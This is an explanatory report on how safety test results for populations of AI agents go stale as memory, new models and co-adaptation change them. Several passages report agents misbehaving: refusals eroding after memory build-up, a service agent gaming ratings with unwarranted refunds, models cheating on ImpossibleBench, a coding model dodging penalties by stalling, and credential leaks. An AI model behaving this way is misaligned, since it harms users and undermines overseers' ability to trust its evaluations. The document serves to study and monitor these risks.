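# How long test results for populations of AI agents stay valid

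## What does a test of an agent population show, and what can change afterwards?

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it plan, use tools and act repeatedly toward a goal. For example, an agent asked to book a restaurant table can look up restaurants, try a booking page, read the reply and try again. Many agents also have a memory, which stores records of past interactions for them to retrieve later. A population is all the agents that interact in one setting, whoever runs them, such as the booking agents in one online marketplace or the agents that handle claims inside one insurance company.

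Before deployment, an operator can run a population test, which means trying the agents out together. Testers usually do this in simulation. They put copies of the agents into an artificial marketplace or office, let them run, and count how often something goes wrong. Testing each agent alone would be cheaper, but it would miss failures that arise only between agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. One of their reasons is that agents with similar underlying models tend to share weaknesses, so an input that makes one agent fail may make them all fail at once.

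A population keeps changing after the test, though. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a later report for the Australian government, describes a booking agent that passes its evaluation in a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents. Six months later, it may face dozens of agents from many providers, all competing for the same scarce slots, in a marketplace where faster responses are expected and rivals have changed their strategies. The booking agent itself may not have changed since the test.

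The example is hypothetical. The same report concludes from talks with a selection of companies that in mid-2026 organisations rarely connected agents to one another deliberately. Agents can still interact without anyone planning it, for instance when a customer's personal agent contacts a company's service agent.

### What a test result states

Suppose testers worry about hoarding, where agents book slots they will later cancel, leaving none for ordinary customers. The testers simulate one day in the marketplace 300 times and never see it. (These figures are invented.) They can then say with 95% confidence that hoarding occurs in less than about 1% of runs, but not that it never occurs. If the rate were 1%, 300 independent runs would all be free of hoarding about 5% of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. The sample size is the number of runs, not agents, because agents in the same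 run react to each other and do not provide independent evidence.

That is still only half of the result. The other half is the list of conditions under which the testers got it:

- the composition of the population, meaning the share that each model, version and configuration makes up, along with the number of agents (six booking agents, four of them on one model and two on another);
- the state of each agent at the start, above all its memory (empty);
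- the environment (forty slots a day, the current booking rules, the current tools);
- the length of the run (one day).

With $c$, $s$, $e$ and $T$ for these conditions, the quantity that the testers estimated is

$$p(c,s,e,T)=\Pr(\text{hoarding within a run of length } T \mid c,s,e).$$

The 300 runs give an estimate of $p$ at one point. The statement "The booking agents hoard in fewer than 1% of cases" is a forecast, because it also covers markets, memories and time spans that nobody tested.

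A small daily risk can add up over a long run. The test is compatible with a rate of one episode per 100 days, or 1% a day. If each day carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one episode in 180 days would be $1-0.99^{180}$, or about 84%. This figure also assumes that day 180 is like day 1, which is doubtful if the agents remember the first 179 days.

Dropping the agents' state from the statement is just as risky. Testers like to start from a clean, stable set-up, but deployed agents seldom stay in one. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for agent memory for assuming that the memory system does not change during the run, whereas operators of deployed agents replace the model behind the memory, or flush or migrate the stored records. As for the environment, *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) points out that the meaning of a tool's interface can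 change without announcement. If a booking page started to treat "hold" as "confirm", the hoarding rate would change even if the agents stayed the same.

The booking agent runs into trouble with composition, because the test covered six agents and the market now has dozens. Testers can partly prepare for this by running the simulation with several different sets of rivals, as Reid and colleagues recommend when an organisation does not know which agents its own will meet. They can then estimate $p$ for several compositions and see how steeply it changes between them, which makes a forecast for a nearby composition much easier to defend. But rivals with strategies that no tester thought of remain outside the tested range.

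Some findings stay valid longer than others. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, what an agent is able to do, from propensity, what it tends to do under deployment conditions. If a test shows that an agent can hoard slots, that finding remains valid when its rivals change. But its hoarding rate is a propensity, and depends on who else is in the market. In an open environment, these conditions are non-stationary, meaning that their statistics change over time. Population tests mostly measure propensities, so their results become outdated.

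### Shelf life

To say when a result has become too old, one first has to say how much error is acceptable. Let $\hat p$ be the estimate from the test, $p_{\text{now}}$ the true rate in the deployed population today, and $\varepsilon$ the largest acceptable gap between the two. The result's shelf life is the time for which

$$|p_{\text{now}}-\hat p|\le\varepsilon .$$

Once the gap exceeds $\varepsilon$, the result is stale.

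How long a test result stays valid therefore depends on how much error the operator tolerates. If the hoarding rate starts at the estimate and climbs by half a percentage point a month, the result lasts two months for an operator who tolerates an error of one point, and ten months for one who tolerates five. It also depends on which behaviour the testers measured. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), which followed the evaluation of one deployed agent over time, found that gains in structured behaviour and changes in severe failures took different paths, so a test that measured both would have stayed valid for a different length of time for each. A result can also go stale because the agents have become safer. If the failure rate has dropped well below the estimate, an operator who relies on the result may be maintaining precautions that no longer do anything.

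Staleness is also easy to miss. *Beyond Component Testing* calls it "evidence decay" when a claim made at release stops being true even though the system never fails a release-time test. This is almost certain to happen in the booking market. If the operator reruns the original simulation after six months, with the original six agents and their empty memories, the booking agent will pass again because the simulation still contains the old market.

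### Stale, or wrong from the start

When hoarding turns up in the real marketplace in month six, it is tempting to blame the passage of time. The test may never have been right, however. Write $p_{\text{launch}}$ for the true rate in the deployed population on its first day and $p_{\text{sim}}$ for the true rate in the simulation, which the testers would have found with unlimited runs. The total error then splits into parts:

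$$p_{\text{now}}-\hat p=(p_{\text{now}}-p_{\text{launch}})+(p_{\text{launch}}-p_{\text{sim}})+(p_{\text{sim}}-\hat p).$$

The first bracket is the change since deployment, and it is the only part that is staleness. The second is the simulation's lack of realism, and the third is chance error from the limited number of runs.

Tests that involve other people's agents are hard to make realistic. An operator usually cannot inspect its competitors' agents or copy them into a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Reid and colleagues note that the operator then has to build plausible stand-ins, and that the outcome depends strongly on the operator's assumptions about how the real agents work. People are no easier to simulate. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, who develop a coding agent at the software company Cursor, write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that models that imitate users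 unavoidably introduce error, and that simulating the computer is much easier than simulating its user.

A realistic simulation can still miss cases. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues compare AI systems that accumulate experience with physical systems that can settle into several stable patterns. Every simulated run may end in a harmless pattern even though some rare sequence of events leads to a harmful one. No number of harmless runs can therefore rule out a harmful pattern, although one harmful run is enough to prove that it exists. The paper offers this as a plausible analogy and calls for experiments to find out how common the problem is.

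The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More runs shrink only the third bracket. Re-simulation, which means running the population test again with an updated copy of the deployed population, addresses the first. But if the simulated customers were unrealistic, re-simulation will repeat that mistake. To tell a flawed test from an outdated one, an operator needs to know how the population behaved at launch, which requires live monitoring (measuring the deployed population while it operates) from the first day. For example, a hoarding rate that was already high in week one suggests that the test was flawed, while a rise in month four suggests that its result went out of date.

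*Reliability of AI Agents* describes a deployment in which an agent's improvement became visible only after correcting for changes in who reviewed its work. Part of an apparent change in a population may therefore come from a change in how people score it.

### The assumption that the tested object is the deployed object

Most safety testing of AI models assumes that developers train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it. Testers rarely state this assumption, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes it explicitly. Freezing means that the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its responses, stop changing. A government institute can therefore test a model, write a report about it, and expect the public to use that same model. The report stays valid until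 the developer releases an update, and then the institute tests again. The post notes that outsiders have little information on how often developers update their models, so even in this simplest case the institute has to take it partly on trust that its report is still valid.

The argument is sound for a single model that answers separate questions. It does not carry over to a population, because a population test also covers other providers' agents. The booking agent's operator could confirm that its model file is identical to the one tested and still have a stale result. If the other providers' agents go from a tenth of the market to two thirds, the population's composition has changed even though every model in it is frozen.

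Frozen weights do not keep an individual agent's behaviour constant either. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe an AI system's output as a draw from a probability distribution that depends on the current input and the system's internal state, which includes the earlier turns of a conversation and any stored memories. In a system with no memory, the state never changes, and the same question always gets the same distribution of answers. Once the system can write to a store and read from it later, two copies with identical weights can come to behave differently because they have had different experiences. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that persistent memory undermines the usual ways to keep a test result current, which are to freeze the model, control its versions and retest after defined changes. *Reliability of AI Agents* provides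 some evidence for this concern. It found that its agent's performance changed outside the recorded releases, so the release history could not show whether older results still held. That was one agent in one deployment. In a population of many agents, most operators can see the release history of only their own.

Fixed weights are still useful because an operator can delete a bad memory or restore the agents from a snapshot, a saved copy of agents, memories and environment at one moment. Continual learning, which here means that the weights themselves change while the model is in use, would take away part of this advantage. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. Users who push back when it refuses a request often turn out to have a legitimate reason, so it gradually refuses less, without any attack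 or released update. After some months, the report on its refusals no longer describes the model. A harmful habit in the weights is also much harder to remove than a harmful document in a store.

Continual learning would undermine a population test even more, because a population's composition is defined by the model versions its agents run. "Four agents on one model and two on another" is informative because the four are alike. If each of them learned from its own customers, the label would no longer predict much about their behaviour. The post observes that there is no natural point at which a continually learning model becomes a new version.

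As far as the public record shows, continual learning of this kind had not become standard in deployed models by late 2026. In January, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that it had not arrived at scale for the most capable ("frontier") models. Transformer's article *Teaching AI to learn*, also from January, agreed that developers freeze the weights at deployment, but reported a prediction by Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution. In May, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote that memory features were widely used, while weight changes after deployment were a research topic. In July, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) said that the field largely treated continual learning as a problem of managing context, the text a model receives as input.

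In November, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu, 2026) still treated "trained once and frozen" as the normal condition of a language model, but reported an exception. An open model with 27 billion parameters examined its own wrong answers, edited its own weights and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it had not seen. Its accuracy kept rising over eight consecutive sessions.

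The closest commercial example is probably Cursor's coding model, Composer. In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues described a cycle in which they collect users' reactions, adjust the weights, test the new version and release it, as often as every five hours. Each version is still trained, frozen, evaluated and then deployed, but very quickly. At that maximum pace, six months would bring close to 900 versions, and the version of Composer included in a population test could be superseded by the same evening. Versions can also differ in important ways. At one point Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalised for code it did not write. The developers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

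Operators also have a reason to avoid continual learning in deployment. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that its main drawback is the loss of certification, since benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one specific set of weights. That may hold the practice back for a while, but even without continual learning, a population can change enough that its test results no longer apply.

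### What changes in the booking market

Even if every model's weights stay fixed, the booking market can still change after its test in three ways. Memory changes the agents that passed, because they keep storing records of past bookings and acting on them later. Newcomers change which agents are in the market. They are models, versions or configurations that were absent from the tested population. Co-adaptation occurs when some agents' behaviour changes how other agents behave or which agents people choose. For example, rivals might start to book earlier because one agent does, and customers might leave the agents that stay slow.

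These changes reinforce one another. When a fast newcomer takes slots from the older agents, they store the lost bookings in memory and begin to reserve earlier or in bulk. The next newcomer then enters a market where reserving in bulk is already normal. A test that added only the newcomer, or only the memories, could miss the hoarding that the two produce together.

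## How does accumulated memory change agents that passed?

The booking agents took their test with empty memories, but they have been storing records ever since their deployment.

### From a stored record to a later action

A language model responds to the text it receives, and memory works by adding to that text. Suppose a booking agent fails to get a table on a busy Friday, then succeeds by reserving three slots and cancelling two. Its software records its actions and their outcome. A week later, to save space, the software uses a language model to replace this record and several others with the summary "On busy nights, reserve several slots and cancel the rest." Then a customer asks for lunch on a quiet Tuesday. The software searches the memory for similar records and retrieves the summary because it is also about reserving tables. It places the summary above the customer's request, the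 model responds to both, and the agent reserves three slots when it needs one.

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, write this as

$$y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,\,r_a(x,\ell)),$$

where $x$ is the new request, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the model, and $r_a(x,\ell)$ the records that memory design $a$ retrieves for that request after $\ell$ past interactions. The model never changes, but the retrieved records do. A test that starts with empty memories and simulates a single day covers only small values of $\ell$.

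Any of these steps can go wrong without an attacker or an obvious blunder. In one of the paper's examples, two legitimate emails gave one employee £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000, and a summariser condensed them into a range for "European staff". When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that appears in neither email. In another, the agent used an old postal code from memory although the email thread it was given contained the correction.

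Agents can also apply a record too widely. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user's request to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up led agents to act on high-stakes tasks without checking. The failures arose both when agents wrote the record and when they acted on it, so better retrieval alone would not have prevented them. More capable models were no safer in this respect. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, stronger models in Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus lines cheated more with memory. The experiments mostly covered one model family and fairly short scenarios.

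### Why a rising count of violations proves little

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested whether memory makes an agent less safe by running an email assistant on a real mailbox from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and counting its violations. The mailbox held 1,867 emails from January 2000 to August 2001. A violation was a response that leaked private information, made an unauthorised commitment or gave harmful guidance.

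The number of violations rose steadily, but it also rose for a copy of the assistant that had no memory. As Enron approached collapse, its staff wrote more emails and on more sensitive subjects, which gave the assistant more opportunities to go wrong with or without memory. The assistant with memory committed more violations overall, but the curve doesn't show how much of the growth came from memory and how much came from the change in the emails.

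If hoarding by booking agents doubles between month one and month six, their operator can't easily tell whether longer memories caused the increase, because the season, the customers and the rivals have changed as well.

The paper's solution is to keep the questions fixed and vary only the memory:

1. Choose a fixed set of probes, here 40 harmless requests.
2. Replay the first $\ell$ interactions to build up a memory, and take a snapshot. The researchers did this at intervals of 200 interactions.
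3. Run every probe against the snapshot in read-only mode, so that the probes themselves leave no records behind.
4. Run every probe again with the same model and settings but no memory.

A violation counts as memory-induced only if another language model, acting as judge, finds the response with memory unsafe and the response without memory safe, and if the unsafe content can be traced to a retrieved record. With $U_a(x,\ell)=1$ for such a case and 0 otherwise, the quantity of interest is the average over the set of probes $\mathcal{T}$:

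$$q_a(\ell)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{T}}U_a(x,\ell).$$

This shows how a test's result changes with the agent's state, $s$ in the earlier notation, when the other conditions stay the same.

### What the probes found

Al-Tawaha and colleagues applied the method to eight memory designs and three kinds of office work. Two were a medical practice and a university registrar, each with about 4,000 computer-generated interactions, and the third was several Enron mailboxes. The memory-induced rate usually rose with $\ell$, but the steepness of the rise depended on the design. On the generated data, the rate reached about 0.3 to 0.5 for designs that search the whole history for similar records. For a short-term memory that returns only the latest records, it stayed flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2. Rates were lower on the Enron mailboxes, about 0.05 to 0.15, but the designs ranked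 in the same order.

Designs that often retrieved summaries instead of original text also tended to do worse. But the effect can occur without summarising, since one of the steeply rising designs stores and returns everything word for word. Breadth of search seems to matter more, although the evidence comes from only eight designs.

The researchers chose these probes from harmless requests on which at least one memory design had already failed in a pilot run, so the high rates do not describe ordinary use. A rate of 0.4 means that memory caused a violation on 40% of requests picked for being likely to provoke one. Rates also rose on randomly chosen requests, but they were lower. With 40 probes, the standard error of a rate of 0.4 is about $\sqrt{0.4\times0.6/40}\approx0.08$, so small differences between designs could be due to chance.

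The judge inflated the numbers further. A person checked 855 pairs of responses, of which the judge had labelled 161 as memory-induced violations. The person agreed with only 81 of those labels, and with fewer than a third of the ones on the registrar's emails. The judge missed no memory-induced violation that the person found, so the published rates are upper bounds. The paper argues that the judge's errors do not depend on the length of the memory and therefore cannot produce a rising trend. This is convincing for most of the errors, but not all. The judge sometimes counted a student's own record as a leak when it was correctly returned to that student, and a longer memory creates more chances for this error. Such cases made up 16% of the disagreements, which is probably too few to explain the whole trend.

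To test whether the order of events matters, the researchers shuffled the interactions before building the memories. Shuffling blocks of 50 left the trend largely intact. When they shuffled every interaction individually, the rates still rose for several designs but fell substantially for one that organises records in a tree. What an agent has stored seems to matter more than the order in which it stored it, so testers might be able to build a realistic memory without reproducing the exact history behind it.

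A second set of tests did without the judge. It used OpenClaw, a platform whose agents work on a user's own computer with access to files and the command line, and the similar platform SecLaw. These agents keep their memory in plain text files. The researchers gave them 20 everyday developer tasks in which following one of the agent's own earlier notes would expose login credentials. The credentials were unique dummy strings, so a simple text search could establish whether one had leaked. Before each task the researchers filled the memory with 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens of unrelated, routine developer conversation. (A token is a piece of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word.)

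The leak rate rose in all seven combinations of model and platform as the harmless filler in memory grew, even though the risky note stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the smallest increase and Claude Haiku 4.5 the largest. GPT-5.4's leaks levelled off at 2 of the 20 tasks on OpenClaw but reached 6 of 20 on SecLaw, so a model's result on one platform may not carry over to another. No agent pointed out that the procedure was unsafe. The paper suggests that a large memory dilutes safety instructions, and that routine talk of configurations makes handling credentials look normal. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations because all the filler was routine talk of this kind.

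### Gradual erosion and sudden collapse

Memory can also make an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through ordinary programming problems for three rounds and store the strategies it derived from them. Its refusal rate for requests for harmful code then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share of requests that succeeded as attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so fewer than half of the lost refusals became successful attacks. A safety test of the original agent would still have greatly overstated the safety of the later one.

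Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found changes in the same direction much more widely. They gave seven models memories collected only from harmless tasks, then tested them on harmful tasks using two benchmarks for web agents and one for simulated household robots. The share of harmful tasks the agents carried out rose in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark, by about 2 to 14 percentage points.

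Longer inputs can degrade a model's performance whatever they contain, so the researchers also ran a control in which they removed the memories and lengthened the agent's instructions by the same amount. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that agents carried out in the second experiment, in which they added to their memories as they worked.

| Model | Web: before | Web: with memories | Web: longer instructions | Household: before | Household: with memories | Household: longer instructions |
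|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 | 22.0 | 17.0 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 | 64.0 | 49.0 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 79.0 | 68.0 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

Lengthening the instructions without adding memories left the figures near their starting values, so the content of the memories is the likely cause. The figures got worse when agents retrieved more records at a time, even though each record was harmless. According to Zhao and colleagues, this happens because records of successful tasks contain instructions for getting things done but almost nothing about when to stop.

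The paper's case analysis complicates this account a little. In the household tests, between 18% and 39% of the switches from safe to unsafe behaviour, depending on the model, happened mainly because the agent had learned from memory to format its output correctly. Before that, it had failed at the harmful task because of formatting errors. Some of the measured loss of safety is therefore a gain in competence. The harm is the same for an operator, but this part of the error arose because the original test counted incompetence as caution, not because its result became outdated.

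Most of the rise came early, and the rates then levelled off without returning to their starting point. In one longer run of more than 800 steps, the rate for Qwen3-32B rose from about 52% to just over 55%, which the paper describes as continued decline. With 657 test cases, each measurement has a standard error of about two points, so the long run is better evidence that the agent did not recover than that it kept getting worse.

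Shao and colleagues found a much more abrupt change in a simulated customer-service agent. They ran it through 100 rounds of conversation and gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when the share of unsafe responses jumped. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating. It then began using refunds to get high ratings.

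This is weak evidence of when the change happened. With ten queries, a single changed response moves the rate by ten percentage points, and with one measurement every ten rounds, a gradual change over nine rounds would look the same as a sudden one. The refund is a plausible cause, and replaying the run without it would help test this.

Gradual change may even be sudden changes averaged together. A curve that averages over many probes and scenarios can look smooth even if each agent changes in jumps, because the jumps come at different times. This is an inference that none of these experiments tested directly. It would affect how long test results can be trusted, because an operator can extend a smooth curve a little way into the future but can't use earlier measurements to predict a jump that depends on one lucky refund.

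*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) simulates how the performance of whole teams of agents declines. In the simulation, detectable drift sets in after a median of 73 interactions, the decline accelerates, and task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6%. The figures come from 847 artificial workflows, for which Rath modelled the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and Claude models and generated the correctness labels synthetically. The abstract and results indicate that the figures are simulated, with words such as "projected". The limitations section is less clear, because it refers to data from enterprise applications in financial services and to observation windows of up to 18 months, as if someone had observed running systems.

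A simulation like this shows what follows from its assumptions about drift, but not whether deployed agents drift or how fast. Later work has already blurred this distinction. Al-Tawaha and colleagues, for instance, cite *Agent Drift* as research that "measures behavioral degradation". In *Agent Drift*, simulated workflows with long-term memory were also more stable than those without, which points in the opposite direction from the experiments above. The paper's list of things to measure, such as how often agents agree and how many messages a handover takes, may still be useful, but its numbers should not be used to estimate how long test results stay valid.

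### What these studies leave open about populations

In almost all of these experiments, one agent works alone in surroundings that do not respond to it. The booking test, however, measured how often hoarding occurs in a market, which is a property of the group. If memory makes every agent a little quicker to act, hoarding may rise much more than any individual agent's rate, because each agent that reserves early gives the others a reason to do the same. Hoarding may also change little, for instance if the booking rules make it expensive.

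Read-only probes cannot settle how accumulated memory changes agents in a market. They keep memories fixed during the measurement, which makes the comparison clean, but a market test also has to capture how agents respond to one another. A population version of the method would load every agent with a memory of a given length, let the agents write new records during the run, and compare the outcome with a matched run that starts with empty memories.

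The effect of accumulated memory also depends on whether agents share it. Suppose, with invented figures, that one of 50 agents learns a bad lesson and its unsafe rate jumps from zero to 60%. If each agent has its own memory, the population average rises by only 1.2 percentage points, but if all 50 read from the same store, the whole population's rate may jump at once. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that malicious content spreads more readily through shared memories than through separate ones. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identifies another way a shared store can fail, which is that outdated records keep circulating.

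In some experiments, influence passes from agent to agent. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, simulated 200 matched pairs of online discussions that differed only in whether the first agent was hostile or constructive. The later agents had neutral instructions and saw a running summary of the discussion along with the message they were replying to.

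A standard toxicity classifier rated all of these summaries clean, with scores well below the usual threshold of 0.5. But the later agents' messages had an average toxicity of 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one. The summaries had dropped the insults but kept the confrontational framing. Some of the difference came from the parent message, but a gap of 0.097 remained when agents received only the summary. Cleaning the finished summaries left most of that gap (0.086 with one method), while cleaning the messages before summarising them almost eliminated it (0.0004).

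The strength of the effect varied widely. These figures are all for GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. In a similar experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden gap was about a tenth as large. Wang and colleagues present their work as evidence of a mechanism because the discussions in their experiments lack the tools and long histories of deployed agents.

*Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) also shows that not every preference spreads through memory. Liu filled a memory store with responses from an agent whose evaluator preferred long answers, then let a second agent retrieve from it. The second agent also began to write at length on an older DeepSeek model, but not on a newer one or on Claude Sonnet 4.6, though the Claude result rests on one exploratory run. A preference for citing authorities did not spread in 15 controlled runs.

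Unsafe conduct can pass between agents in a similar way. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that agents which rarely misbehaved on normal tasks often continued unsafe work begun by another agent, although the experiment did not show such behaviour spreading by itself through a population. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a much larger simulation from 2024, in which Gu and colleagues had deliberately planted malicious content spread among up to a million simulated agents. No one has measured whether ordinary, harmless memories change the behaviour of a large population of current agents over months. Even for single agents, *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) cautions that such findings do not establish how common memory failures are in deployed systems.

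### Resets, limits and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to reset the agents' memory regularly. If each booking agent's memory were erased every night, the agent would start day 180 with the same empty memory it had at the start of the one-day test, and memory could no longer make the result outdated. But the agent would also lose useful information, such as a customer's nut allergy.

*MemGuard* (2026) followed agents through long streams of tasks without resetting their memories. Those using a memory system called ReasoningBank only gradually overtook agents with no memory, so agents that reset every night would never reach the point where memory gives them an advantage. A reset also leaves other traces in place, such as shared files, existing reservations, and what rival agents have stored about the agent's past behaviour.

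A less drastic option is to keep only the most recent records, like the short-term memory whose violation rate stayed flat. This also helps testers. If an agent keeps its last 500 records, its memory is full after 500 interactions, so a test that starts with a full memory covers the largest one the agent will ever have. However, the contents will still change with the market. The agent also loses older commitments and corrections, and a recent bad lesson does as much damage as before. In the customer-service experiment, the refund that did the damage would have been among the latest records. The short-term memory also still caused violations on 10% to 20% of the hard probes, even though its rate stayed flat.

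Records can also fade with disuse. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose a design that gives each record the weight

$$w(\Delta\tau)=\exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{\Delta\tau}{\eta}\right)^{\kappa}\right),$$

where $\Delta\tau$ is the time since the agent last successfully retrieved it, $\eta$ sets the timescale and $\kappa$ the shape of the decline. The system archives or deletes a record when its weight falls below a threshold. With $\eta=30$ days, $\kappa=1$ and a threshold of 0.05, this happens after about 90 days without use. The proposal is conceptual and comes without experiments. It also has an awkward consequence, because every retrieval restarts the clock. A habit like reserving several slots, which the agent may retrieve daily, would never expire, while a rarely needed safety warning would.

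Other remedies keep the records and try to change how agents use them. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as reference only and decide independently. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Zhao and colleagues stored refusals alongside successes, which limited the rise in harmful actions, but the agents also began to refuse harmless tasks and completed fewer of them.

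Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, compared safety instructions with a tool that lets an agent correct its own memory. They deliberately seeded the memories with misleading entries, which makes the failure rates high. In question-answering tasks, Qwen3-235B gave unsafe advice in 77% of cases by the third round. Safety instructions reduced this to 45% and the correction tool to 17%. When simulated users rewarded risky advice, the failure rate with the tool was 27%. In tasks that involved other software, where the misleading entries were records of past procedures, the tool helped much less, reducing the failure rate from 83% to 70%.

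Al-Tawaha and colleagues instead check the records after the agent retrieves them and before it responds. A memory-induced violation can happen only if the agent has retrieved an unsuitable record, so the risk can be detected at that point. Their monitor compares the people and attributes in the request with those in each retrieved record, and considers each record's age and similarity to the request. If it predicts a violation, the system can drop the suspicious records, respond without memory or send the case for verification.

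The monitor caught 97.0% of the violations at the medical practice and 98.4% at the registrar. Its F1 scores, which combine the share of violations caught (recall, $R$) with the share of alarms that are correct (precision, $P$), were only 0.692 and 0.573. Solving $F_1=2PR/(P+R)$ for $P$ gives a precision of about 0.54 and 0.40, so roughly half of the alarms were false. Each false alarm removes useful memories from the agent or takes up someone's time. The true precision may be lower, because the labels used for scoring came from the judge that flagged too much.

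The monitor also checks whether information about one person or situation has mistakenly turned up in another. A monitor of this kind would probably not flag "On busy nights, reserve several slots and cancel the rest", because it names no one and reveals nothing.

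## What happens when new models and versions join?

A nightly memory reset would keep each booking agent as it was in the test, but the population's composition ($c$ in the earlier notation) would still change. Operators move their agents to newer models, new operators arrive, and providers eventually switch off old models.

### How long a model stays in service

Providers announce retirements in advance. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that Claude Opus 4.1 lasted one year, counting from the date in its name, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months, until 30 November 2026. Anthropic retired eight models from its own platforms between January and early December 2026, and promises at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. It will shut down GPT-5 and GPT-5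 mini, released in August 2025, on 11 December 2026, after 16 months.

These dates limit how long the results of any population test can stay valid. If testers build their simulation around a model released six months ago, and that model lasts as long as these did, it has six to ten months left. After that, the deployed population can't match the tested one, even if its operators want it to.

New releases change the composition much sooner. *OpenAI API models*, a volunteer-maintained list on endoflife.date, shows that OpenAI released four versions of its Sol model within 131 days: GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, GPT-6 Sol on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. The older versions stayed available. In early December, Anthropic listed 16 active Claude models, so readers of a test report that mentions only "two Claude agents" can't tell which models the testers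 used.

Both companies advise customers to test a replacement before switching. OpenAI suggests running representative requests on the old and new models and comparing outputs, speed and cost. Like any test of a single agent, this would miss a replacement that books tables well but causes the other agents in the market to hoard.

### How quickly agents switch

People who chat with a model switch to new versions quickly, but software can take much longer. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. Seven weeks later, Tech Digest's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and Other Older ChatGPT Models in February 2026* (2026) quoted the company as saying that the vast majority of ChatGPT usage had shifted to GPT-5.2, with only 0.1% of daily users still choosing GPT-4o. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but will keep it running for developers until 14 January 2027, so an agent built on it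 could stay in the market for another eleven months.

Developers who can choose freely among providers switch models quickly. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models. *State of AI* (2026) reports that two DeepSeek models accounted for over half of its open-model usage in late 2024. By the end of the study period, no open model had more than a quarter, and new models often reached large-scale use within weeks of release.

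*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates that closed models from the four largest US labs fell from 64% of OpenRouter's weekly traffic to 23%, even though their traffic grew nearly fortyfold, from 0.34 to 13.2 trillion tokens. A population's composition can therefore change substantially without established providers losing business. An operator that checks only whether familiar rivals are still present would miss this change.

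Other deployments hardly update. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) is a year-long study of publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a program for hosting models on one's own machine. Until September 2025, the most common version of the program kept pace with new releases, but old versions dominated after that. For open models hosted by companies, *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found several versions of the same model in use side by side, but its data is a single snapshot, which can't show how fast one version replaces another.

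Some agents move to a new model within weeks and others keep their old one for a year, so the mix of models widens. None of these figures describes a single interacting population, and a small market can change far more abruptly. If one operator runs 10 of a market's 40 booking agents, it can change a quarter of the market in a day by switching them all to a new model.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, gives an idea of how fast an open population can grow. It reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), and its homepage later showed 2.8 million, as reproduced in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). Most of these accounts never posted or commented. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted about 185,000 agents that did. It also cites an investigation by the security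 firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million accounts.

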